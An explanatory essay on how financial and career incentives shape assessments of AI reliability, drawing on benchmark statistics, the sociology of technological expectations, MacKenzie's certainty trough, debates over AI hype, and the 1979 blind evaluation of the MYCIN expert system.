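# How funding and hiring incentives around AI shape assessments of its reliability

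## What counts as an assessment of AI's reliability, and who gains from it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now write software, answer customers' questions and help to read medical images, and people have to decide how far to trust the results. A hospital decides whether to buy a diagnostic program, for example, and a funding agency chooses between proposals. These decisions rest on assessments, which are judgements of a system's reliability that other people act on. An assessment can be a test score, a research paper, an audit, a grant review or a purchase. Many of the people who make assessments stand to gain or lose by them. They may own shares in the developer, hope for a grant, or have built a reputation by warning about the technology. Such a tie is a conflict of interest whether or not it changes the assessment.

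Long before the present AI boom, scholars asked how far money and careers distort technical judgement about medicines, genomics and earlier generations of AI. Both overestimating and underestimating AI's reliability can do harm, since a clinic may install a program that misses tumours or go without one that would have found them.

### Reliability, capability and the tests for them

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results under the conditions in which people will use it, whereas capability is what it can do at its best. A program that translates nine contracts perfectly and drops a clause from the tenth is very capable, but a law firm would still need someone to read all ten.

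Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure accuracy and reliability separately for AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out multi-step tasks. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, the Princeton group checked whether an agent gives the same result on repeated runs, whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and how much harm its failures cause. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose a good deal, while the overall reliability score, which excludes harm, rose only slightly.

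That finding depends partly on the scoring. For a task that an agent completes with frequency *p*, the group's score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36. An agent that starts to succeed at a task it had always failed can therefore lose points. The group wanted a measure independent of accuracy, and this is only one component of the total, but a buyer who needs correct answers should not rely on it alone.

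Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare systems. A score means little without a baseline, the existing method that the new system is compared with. For example, 90% accuracy at spotting fraud is no improvement if the bank's old rules reach 93%. External validation means testing a system on data and in places that its makers did not use to build it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) gives a medical example, in which a tool that predicts disease from one hospital's images may fail at another.

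A leading benchmark score may not carry over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. This is one employer's experience, and the employer chose both the tasks and the standard.

### Five attempts at the same task

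If a system succeeds on 80% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, then over five attempts it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.2⁵) and about a 33% chance of succeeding every time (0.8⁵). A press release could accurately report any of these three percentages.

Researchers write the at-least-once measure as pass@k and the every-time measure as pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work that needs consistency. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic checks on five candidate programs and keep the one that works, while an airline that handles the same kind of refund every day needs pass^k. Developers also compare pass@k with pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the gap between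 the two reveals solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently, which further training might make more common.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which changes how repetition affects the results. A system that always completes eight tasks out of ten and never completes the other two also averages 80%, but the share of tasks it completes every time stays at 80% however often they are repeated. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been about 0.03%. Its failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, and a buyer who could find out which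 ones might rely on it for much of the rest.

Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, succeeded on 51.7% of attempts in the same test. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries and 10.9% every time. Opus 5 leads it by 15 percentage points on single attempts and by 37 on the share of tasks completed every time.

The required success rate matters just as much for the time horizon, a widely quoted measure of progress from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time humans take to complete software tasks that a model solves with 50% probability. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR results relayed on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

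### Who makes the assessments

Large sums depend on such numbers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that staff options and other equity came to nearly $250 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) says the seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together expected to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Much of that money is a bet that customers will find AI dependable enough to pay for.

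Developers have the most obvious stake, but nearly everyone who assesses AI could gain from a verdict in one direction or the other.

| Assessor | Typical assessment | What a favourable verdict can bring | What an unfavourable verdict can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test scores at a product's launch | Sales, investment, a higher share price, recruits | A reputation for candour; faults found before customers find them |
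| Academics | Research papers | Grants, computing credits, jobs in industry | A publication that overturns a well-known claim |
| Grant reviewers | Scores for proposals | More money for their own field | Less competition for their own projects |
| Independent evaluators | Audits and tests before release | Continued access to the developer's systems | Public attention; support from worried donors |
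| Buyers | Trials and purchase decisions | Vindication of money already spent | A lower price; protection for existing staff |
| Journalists | News reports | Readers for a breakthrough | Readers for a failure |
| Critics | Essays, testimony, books | Credit for fairness | Standing as someone who saw the trouble coming |

A single study can involve several of these interests. Rabanser and colleagues thank the funders Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving for support, and OpenAI and Google for computing credits. They tested models from both companies, and the results were unfavorable to each. But a group that proposes new measures of reliability also has an interest in finding that the old ones miss something, because it then has more to publish. A reader cannot determine from these interests alone whether the numbers are right.

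An independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's systems, may depend on the developer for access even if it takes no money. METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal.

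### From the question to the headline

Incentives can shape an assessment of AI before there are any results. They may influence the question, as when a salesman asks whether a system can ever do the job and an insurer asks how often it fails. They may also influence the choice of test. In the business tasks of Li and colleagues, the older model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of attempts in retail and 8.3% in car insurance, so an enthusiast and a sceptic could each quote a true figure. Companies also have a growing say in the tests their products face. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, which summarises an article in *Science*, lists key benchmarks among the areas where industry is gaining influence, along with academic publications and the most advanced models.

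Tests can also have errors that benefit nobody. Rabanser and colleagues discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in them, such as faulty answer keys. The models' accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26 tasks, so the flawed test had understated what they could do.

The choice of baseline leaves similar room. Li and colleagues, who worked or interned at Microsoft, also used their test environment to train a version of Qwen3.8-27B, which succeeded on 60.8% of attempts. It scored nine points above the untrained version, 3.4 points above the much larger Kimi-K3 and 2.5 points above GPT-6 Astra, but almost six points below Claude Opus 5. In describing their experiments, the researchers write that the trained model surpasses GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, though its lead over GPT-6 Astra is not much larger than the standard error of either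 score. Their results table shows all the comparisons.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the time horizons and finds that counting failed human attempts, which METR's method leaves out, raises them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An analyst who wanted a particular answer would therefore have more freedom to shift the estimated horizons than to shift how fast they grow.

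Selective reporting happens after the analysis, when someone chooses to publish only the favourable results. It is hard to detect when papers give few details. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that many papers give only a single-attempt success rate, too often from one run of the benchmark, and that too few state the number of runs.

Readers can also make an assessment sound more certain than it is when they repeat it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, but headlines seldom have room for the interval. By March 2026, she thought her own January forecast of about 24 hours by the end of the year was much too conservative.

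### Selection, behaviour and attention

Money can influence an assessment of AI by determining who makes it, without changing anyone's mind. A company that hires only people who expect AI to transform medicine will receive optimistic reports from sincere staff, and a charity that funds only researchers who are worried about AI will receive gloomy ones.

These incentives can also change how people behave once they have the job. They may keep running analyses until they get a result they like. Thais describes a "novelty trap", a term from the social scientist Steve Rayner, in which plentiful money and short deadlines reward researchers for exaggerating how fast and inventive their work is and for playing down safety and reliability problems. In the extreme case, people cheat. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which broke the rules of the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet to get a score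 it could use in marketing.

Finally, incentives can affect which results people notice. If 20 teams each test the same system on 50 tasks, and its true success rate is 80%, luck alone will typically put the highest score around 90% and the lowest around 70%. If investors circulate the highest score and critics the lowest, both audiences will be misinformed. Publishing all 20 results would help, but rules against misconduct would not, because no team did anything wrong.

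### Motive, correlation and bias

An incentive could distort an assessment through any of these routes, but this does not show that it did. An employee with $40 million in shares has a motive to praise the product, but may also know it better than any outsider and may be right.

A correlation between company funding and reported reliability is better evidence of bias than a motive alone. If company-funded studies report higher reliability than other studies, the cause could be sponsorship bias, a systematic difference due to who paid. But companies may also pay mainly for studies of products that already work well, in which case the higher reliability reported would be correct.

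To demonstrate bias, researchers need to compare how people with and without a stake in the outcome rate the same system on the same tasks. If those with a stake consistently give higher ratings, and both groups had equal skill and access, the stake is the likely cause. Otherwise, a low rating from outsiders may show only that they did not know how to get good work out of the system.

An experiment that changes the incentive would provide even stronger evidence. One could show identical test records to a few hundred reviewers, pay a random half of them a bonus for favourable verdicts and the others a flat fee, and compare what they write. Because the bonus is assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the money. A research grant or a share option might not have an effect of the same size. The experimenter would also have to know beforehand how reliable the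 system really was to tell which group judged it more accurately.

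## How do promises about a technology shape what people believe about it?

People often have to decide what to do about a technology before they can test a working system. An investor choosing between start-ups, or a ministry planning a research programme, has little to go on except what engineers and companies say the technology will do. Sociologists call such a statement an expectation when others use it to coordinate money and effort. The sociology of expectations, which took shape in the 1990s, studies how people make these statements and what happens when others act on them.

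Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the study of expectations about technology as looking at the future instead of into it. A sociologist who studies fusion power this way asks who is promising working reactors, who has begun to rely on the promise, and what those people would lose if it failed. She does not predict whether the reactors will work. Her answers may explain why a belief spreads, but they cannot show whether it is correct.

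### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that people turn promises into requirements. Suppose a team of engineers says that a new filter could clean waste water at half the present cost. If enough colleagues and officials find this plausible, the filter gets onto the agenda of a firm or a ministry. The team can then win a protected space, which means money, staff and time to work on the filter before it has to compete with those already on sale. In return, the sponsors now require the filter to halve the cost by an agreed date. Firms that promised nothing come under pressure too, because their shareholders want to know why they have no such filter.

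Van Lente and a colleague, Arie Rip, followed this process in membrane technology, a way of filtering liquids and gases. At conferences and in interviews, people asked what Shell was planning, what Japan's innovation programmes contained and how far companies in California had got. Many engineers were reacting to competitors and afraid of being left behind, rather than finding a problem and then solving it, as engineers are supposed to do. At first "membrane technology" was little more than a name for a hoped-for field. The name attracted funds for research, and each group took the others' research as proof that the field was real. One interviewee told van Lente that membrane technology must matter because someone from a university was writing its history.

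Firms that treat each other's spending as evidence can all be wrong, though they can also be right, as with the membranes now used in many desalination plants. The technology companies that planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026 must likewise judge whether their rivals are spending because they know something or because they too fear being left behind. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promises can make a new technology seem necessary. People may then argue about how fast to adopt it without asking whether they should.

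Believing a promise about the future can help make it true. If investors believe that AI will read medical scans well in 2030, their money pays for the data and engineers that might bring this about. But belief doesn't change how reliable a program is today. If a hospital believes that a current program finds 95% of tumours when it really finds 80%, the program still misses 20%. A salesman who moves from what AI "will" do to what it "does" within one presentation is therefore making a much stronger claim, and one that the hospital can check.

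### Pig organs and the memory of past promises

Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and others close to the field, ran focus groups with members of the public and read documents going back two decades or more.

In the early 1990s researchers learned to give pig tissue some genetic features of the human immune system, which revived the discredited idea of transplanting animal organs into people. One of the leading British companies expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. The main obstacle seemed to be hyperacute rejection, in which the patient's immune system destroys the new organ almost at once. A commercial researcher recalled that people had expected pig organs to behave like human ones once that problem was solved, but there were further immune barriers.

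Long before anyone could test the promise, it had influenced who would judge the evidence. A government regulator told the interviewers that the committee overseeing the field included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, because everyone was thinking of whole organs. Yet animal cells might also have had uses in the brain.

The interviewees explained the optimism in several ways. A kidney surgeon blamed a prominent scientist who had talked as if clinical trials were a week away, and a drug company that had believed it. Another researcher pointed to the large market for drugs that suppress the immune system. These explanations are plausible, but many of the interviewees had shared the hopes they were recalling years later, so they had some reason to put the blame elsewhere. Brown and Michael also warn that people tend to revise their memory of old expectations to fit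 what happened.

The interviewees mostly agreed about xenotransplantation's past but disagreed about what it implied for stem cells, then the newer hope. The kidney surgeon thought xenotransplantation had failed because putting a pig kidney into a human being goes against basic biology. The surgeon saw no such conflict with stem cells and expected them to advance quite quickly. A researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, known for its work on cloning, expected stem cells to run into the same obstacles, because scientists working on them would face the same need to raise money and the same pressure to hype their work.

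People now argue about AI in the same way. A sceptic may compare it to expert systems, the rule-based programs that companies bought in the 1980s, while an enthusiast may compare it to the early internet. Either comparison is informative only if the cause of the earlier failure or success is also present today, and people can usually choose which precedent to cite.

Such arguments also affect the outcome. Brown and Michael point out that the Roslin researcher's warning about stem cells made it a little harder for the technology's promoters to win allies. Forecasts can raise or cut a field's funding, depending on whether they predict success or failure. The verdict on pig organs was not final. The Roslin researcher wondered whether the field would have a second phase, and in March 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient.

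### The certainty trough

Brown and Michael turned to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work on nuclear missiles to explain why some people believed the promises more than others. MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) drew on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defence officials, including the former US defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger. Nobody could test the missiles under the conditions in which they would be used without a nuclear war, so people had to infer how accurate they were, and some were more confident in that accuracy than others.

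MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, proposes that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people who use or promote it but did not make it, such as a general who receives the accuracy figure in a briefing. Uncertainty is higher among the people who produce the knowledge, such as the engineers who run the tests, because they have seen the odd results and the judgement calls. It is also higher among opponents and people committed to a rival technology. If uncertainty is plotted with producers on the left, users and promoters in the middle, and opponents on the right, the line dips in the middle, and this dip is the certainty trough. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect that those closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing of it fear it.

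A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), also discusses *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough* and gives Barry Goldwater as an example of the doubters on the right of the graph. Goldwater, who ran for president in 1964, wanted the United States to spend more on bombers and made the missiles' supposed accuracy a campaign issue. The post objects that the horizontal axis mixes closeness to the work with political position. The graph has no obvious place for an engineer who knows the missiles intimately but still prefers bombers.

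The vertical axis has a similar problem. Suppose an AI system completes 80% of a firm's insurance claims correctly. Its engineer guesses that the figure is between 60% and 95%, the sales manager says 90%, and a union official who opposes the purchase says 30%. The official may be as sure as the manager. She has a low opinion of the system, but only the engineer is uncertain about it. The left side of the curve therefore records doubt about what the figure should be, while the right side often records disbelief in the official figure.

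Some of the dip probably comes from details being lost as results are passed on. For example, a headline that gives one of METR's time horizons without the wide interval around it leaves out most of the reason for doubt. If that is the main cause, printing the interval next to the number should make users less certain. It will have less effect on users who already have a stake in the technology and would rather not know about its uncertainties.

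### Doubtful in the laboratory, certain before investors

Scientists often make very confident claims about their own inventions, which seems to contradict MacKenzie's curve. Brown and Michael answer that one person can occupy two positions on it. A biologist knows from her research how many experiments failed, but when she uses the results to attract investment as an entrepreneur, she becomes a user of her own findings. They argue that she can move between doubt and certainty without necessarily feeling any contradiction.

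This switch can be profitable. Expectations can immediately raise a company's share value, which the company can use to pay staff and fund research, whether or not it later keeps the promise. If the technology fails, investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the loss, while the entrepreneurs move on to a newer field. Brown and Michael conclude that little restrains exaggeration. That seems too strong, because a founder with a record of broken promises may struggle to raise money again, and Brown and Michael themselves observe that failed expectations have badly damaged the reputations of professions and industries.

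*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a similar switch within single documents by the heads of AI companies. In one essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company had so far said little about AI's benefits. Amodei wrote that AI companies that dwell on them can come across as propagandists, and expressed distaste for leaders who talk like prophets. The essay then describes those benefits at length. *The Compulsory Imaginary* calls this a "self-exemption move", which lets an author disown prophecy while still making prophecies. A kinder reading is that Amodei was warning readers about an obvious conflict of interest. Either way, the disclaimer is not evidence for or against the predictions that follow it.

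What AI scientists say they believe may therefore depend on the occasion. The same person could give a cautious answer in an anonymous questionnaire and a bold one in a pitch to investors, so it would be a mistake to treat the two answers as the opinions of different camps.

### When users see the faults first

*Seductive Simulations?*, a 2005 article by Lahsen, reports that climate modellers were sometimes less able than some users to spot their models' shortcomings. Lahsen observed and interviewed people who build general circulation models, the computer programs that project how greenhouse gases will change the climate, and the atmospheric scientists who work with them. The finding challenges MacKenzie's curve, which suggests that the people who make a technology are the best judges of it.

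Lahsen also found it hard to say who counted as a maker, because several groups in different places contribute to one climate model. A cloud specialist, for example, makes one part of the program and has to trust other people's work on the ocean part. That specialist would be on the left of the curve for the clouds and in the trough for the ocean.

Other climate scientists describe their work more as MacKenzie does. Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* that people who know more about models trust them less and test them harder. This is compatible with Lahsen's observation, since modellers could distrust their models in general and still miss particular faults. Lahsen's observation does not show that the projections were wrong, because scientists also check the models against past climates.

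AI systems also have many makers. One company trains a model, another builds it into a program for reading scans, and a hospital runs the program on its patients. A radiologist there who checks every result for a year may know more about how the program fails on those patients than anyone at the company that trained the model. Although she is a user of the software, she produces knowledge about its reliability, and a buyer should probably ask her before asking the developer.

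Insiders can also be wrong to doubt a technology, as Cotra of METR decided she had been in her forecast of AI progress. The certainty trough describes how confidence varies among groups, so it can't be used to determine which group is right.

### What AI researchers say about hype

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report with a chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The chapter, by a group chaired by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, includes a survey of the research community. Of those who answered, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches the reality, and 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research. Most also favoured community efforts to check claims about AI (78%) and to teach the public, including journalists and venture capitalists, about the variety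 of AI techniques (87%).

Only 36% of those who took the wider survey chose to answer this part, and people annoyed by hype were presumably more likely to do so. If everyone who skipped it thought that perception matches reality, the 79% would shrink to about 28% of all respondents. The chapter warns about this bias. The wording is ambiguous, because a researcher who thinks the public underestimates AI would also disagree that perception matches reality. The panel took the answers to mean that people found the perception overblown, which is probably what most respondents meant, though the percentages alone do not show it.

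The survey can't show whether the certainty trough applies to AI. People close to AI were more doubtful than they thought the public was, which seems to fit, but the survey covered their views of other people's beliefs and not how sure they were of their own. It also did not compare researchers with the engineers who build commercial systems or the customers who use them. An academic might belong on the left of MacKenzie's graph as a maker of AI, or on the right as an outsider who competes with companies for students and attention. The curve predicts doubt in both places, so a doubtful academic fits it either way.

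A fair test would use one system and a fixed set of tasks, such as 500 insurance claims. The system's engineers, academics who had no part in building it, paying customers and declared opponents would each estimate how many claims it would settle correctly and give a range they were 90% sure of. If MacKenzie is right, the customers' ranges will be the narrowest. Running the system would then show which group's ranges contained the true figure most often, which an opinion survey can't show.

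Such a test needs to name one system because "AI" covers very different technologies. The AAAI chapter cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that talking about "AI" is like having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines. Narayanan told Fortune that knowledge workers can already use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to analyse data and build software. He is sceptical about programs that companies market as able to predict people's behaviour for decisions about hiring, insurance or bail. If a survey asked him only whether the public overrates AI, he would have to give one answer for both kinds.

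### Why the hype cycle predicts little

The best-known account of technological promises is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time from the business research company Gartner. It has five stages. Something triggers interest in a technology, expectations climb to an inflated peak, they collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", they recover as people learn what the technology is good for, and they level off when it becomes productive. (MacKenzie's trough is unrelated. It is a dip in doubt across groups of people.) *AI Perception vs. Reality* accepts the curve as a general description of AI's history.

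Before the present boom, Brown and Michael identified the basic flaw in curves of this kind. People infer that a technology is young because expectations are high, then explain the high expectations by saying it is young. Without a separate way to tell how far the technology has developed, the curve shows only what people are saying about it.

The curve's flexibility also makes it hard to refute. According to the AAAI chapter, Gartner estimated in November 2024 that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak. Two years later, investors put large sums into Anthropic's share listing. A defender of the curve could reply that investment is not the same as hype, that hype has fallen slowly, or that AI agents have started a new cycle. Any of these might be true, but because the curve is compatible with all of them, an investor in 2024 could not have used it to decide what to do.

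A single line also hides disagreement. The kidney surgeon and the Roslin researcher held opposite views of stem cells in the same period, and an average would have matched neither view. The line measures expectations, which can fall while a product gets more reliable. A clinic that refuses a diagnostic program because AI is "in the trough" is relying on public mood when it could test the program.

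The curve is a reasonable reminder that early promises often disappoint. To turn the curve into a forecast, someone would have to say in advance what they will measure, when it will peak and how far it will fall. The AAAI survey included a question about a related idea, a public store of AI predictions that people would check regularly. The chapter reports 59% support for it, but its figures for agreement and strong agreement add up to 69%.

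### Is hype a problem because it is inaccurate?

Thais defines AI hype as any claim about a system's performance, capabilities or workings that lacks rigorous support from evidence or theory. The evidence has to come from well-designed, reproducible research and hold outside the original experiment, and the claim's wording has to match the evidence. For example, if a model does well on a multiple-choice test, its developer should report the score rather than claim that the model understands language.

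By this definition, an unsupported claim is hype even if it later comes true. The definition also covers unsupported pessimism if applied evenly, although Thais is mainly concerned with overestimation. In 2017 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that self-driving cars were possible "right now", which was premature. Thais recounts that by 2022 the backlash had led some people to conclude that such cars would not succeed. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

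Wording can mislead even when the facts behind it are sound, so checking only the numbers can miss part of the problem. Thais mentions a paper by DeepMind, Google's AI company, that called a Go-playing program "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge". The program did beat the best human players, and it learned without records of human games, but people designed it and gave it the rules. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that human-like language of this kind helps produce the misunderstandings that hype depends on.

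Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, object to hype less because it is inaccurate than because it helps to entrench AI, meaning that the industry gains power and resources, AI spreads rapidly, and the public loses its say over the technology's direction. They therefore consider teaching people to spot false claims the wrong remedy. They recommend contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of those who promote AI and organising to pursue alternatives. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, also consider calling things hype inadequate, and give the example of officials revoking visas because AI tools had flagged someone's speech. A more accurate tool would not satisfy a person who thinks the government should not monitor speech at all.

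Thais could reply that people need accurate information to decide what to contest. A patient group should respond differently to a scanner that misses tumours than to one that finds them but ties the hospital to a single supplier. Exaggerated claims also help companies win contracts, so exposing them is one way to resist. False expectations also waste effort on work that has little to do with corporate power. *AI Perception vs. Reality* describes social scientists who looked for new occupations for truck drivers because of predictions about self-driving trucks that did not come true on time.

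The best answer available to Chowdhary, Zhang and Green is that the evidence may come too late to matter. Nobody can check in 2026 whether a system will be dependable in 2030, and by the time the evidence arrives, a hospital may have dismissed its staff and signed a ten-year contract. Van Lente's account of how promises become requirements supports this answer, because people commit themselves while the promise is still untested.

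Opposition to AI could also backfire. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that protest against AI as a whole can amplify hype, because it supports the story of a powerful and threatening technology, which executives use to exaggerate what their products can do. They prefer public education, accountability and the use of existing regulations. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, likewise asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media. The scheme in Morris (2026), *VET*, helps clarify such cases by sorting statements about AI according to the speaker's view of whether it is good or bad, how effective it is, and where it is heading. Someone who expects AI to destroy most jobs and someone who expects it to cure most diseases disagree about whether it is good, but both assume that it works,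 and a protester who shares that assumption may be advertising the product. Researchers could study whether this happens often enough to matter by asking customers to rate a product's reliability before and after they read about a protest against it.

The claim that hype entrenches AI also needs evidence. AI could spread through hospitals because executives believed a keynote speech or because the hospitals tried it and it helped, and the sales figures might look the same in both cases. A researcher would have to find out whether the buyers had tested the system and whether it worked once in use, so even an analysis of power requires judgements of accuracy.

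## How were the reliability claims for expert systems made and tested?

Companies bought expert systems in the 1980s based on promises that can now be checked. A Stanford team had outside doctors judge one system's advice without knowing that a computer had produced it. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used another system and measured what it saved. Years later, a researcher followed up on the systems first reported as successes.

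### How an expert system worked

An expert system was a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote what they learned as rules, mostly in the form "if A and B, then C". A separate inference program chose which rules to apply to each case. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections, had about 450 rules and another 1,000 facts in tables.

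MYCIN reasoned backwards from possible conclusions, such as that a certain bacterium was a likely cause. It looked up the rules that could support the conclusion, and then the rules that could establish their conditions. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, such as a laboratory result, it prompted the doctor to enter it. Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number for how much the evidence should strengthen belief in the conclusion. For supporting evidence, this was roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removed, (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)), where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability given the evidence. If a symptom raised the probability of an infection from 40% to 70%, the factor would be 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

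These numbers looked more rigorous than they were. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of a book about the project, MYCIN's developers concede that their attempt to justify the factors with probability theory was flawed. The factors also reflected the danger of leaving an infection untreated, so a factor of 0.8 did not mean that MYCIN would be right 80% of the time. This mattered little in practice, because the advice hardly changed when the team made the factors much coarser.

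The rules mattered far more, since MYCIN had no other knowledge to use when a case lay outside them. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, calls such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died long before then. McCarthy also got MYCIN to accept a sample of amniotic fluid from a male patient. Most doctors would catch both mistakes, so MYCIN's reliability depended partly on having a user who knew when to overrule it.

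*The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter by the MYCIN team, warns that new rules can interact with old ones and spoil the program's advice on cases it used to handle well. The team recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change.

### The promises behind the money

AI had already disappointed governments once. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had not made the major impact its researchers had promised, and the council cut its support for much of the research.

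Interest returned in 1982, when Japan began its Fifth Generation project. The government spent more than $400 million over ten years to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse with their users. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which put £350 million of public and private money into advanced computing, including expert systems. That same year DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA promised a vehicle that would drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. These hopes became requirements of the kind van Lente describes once officials wrote them into a schedule.

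### A blind test of MYCIN

The developers formally tested MYCIN three times. In the first test, Stanford specialists reviewed its advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood and approved of just under 75% of it. Ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, later reviewed an improved version, and approval was again about 75%. The team had wanted 90% before anyone used MYCIN on patients, but did not know what score a human expert would get. The judges also knew they were assessing a computer, and if this biased them, it probably made them harsher. One complained that the program had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

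The third test in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis, picked by a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each chose a treatment for every patient from the same written summaries, and the team added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the ten prescriptions for each patient. The specialists saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and were not told that one came from a program.

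| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable microbe (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| The patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
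| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, though only two ratings ahead of the best Stanford specialist. The patients' own doctors matched MYCIN on the last two measures, but often by prescribing several drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they prescribed two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

When Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, reanalysed the ratings, he found that two judges could be expected to disagree four times in ten about whether a treatment was acceptable. He also scored the judges' own recommendations by how the other judges had rated the same treatments. The judges averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than any of the ten prescribers, including MYCIN. The test therefore supports the claim that MYCIN's advice was as good as that of Stanford's specialists, but not that it was better than the best specialists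 available.

Yu and colleagues wrote that the data demonstrated MYCIN's reliability, but ten cases are too few to show that. A program that missed the microbe in one case out of five would still have about an 11% chance of getting through ten cases without a miss. The team had also tried MYCIN on several hundred other cases, but without blinded outside judges. Repeating the test on the same summaries would have provided no new information, because the program gave the same answer to the same facts. The team still had to learn how MYCIN would do with the next hundred patients, and with busy doctors typing in the facts.

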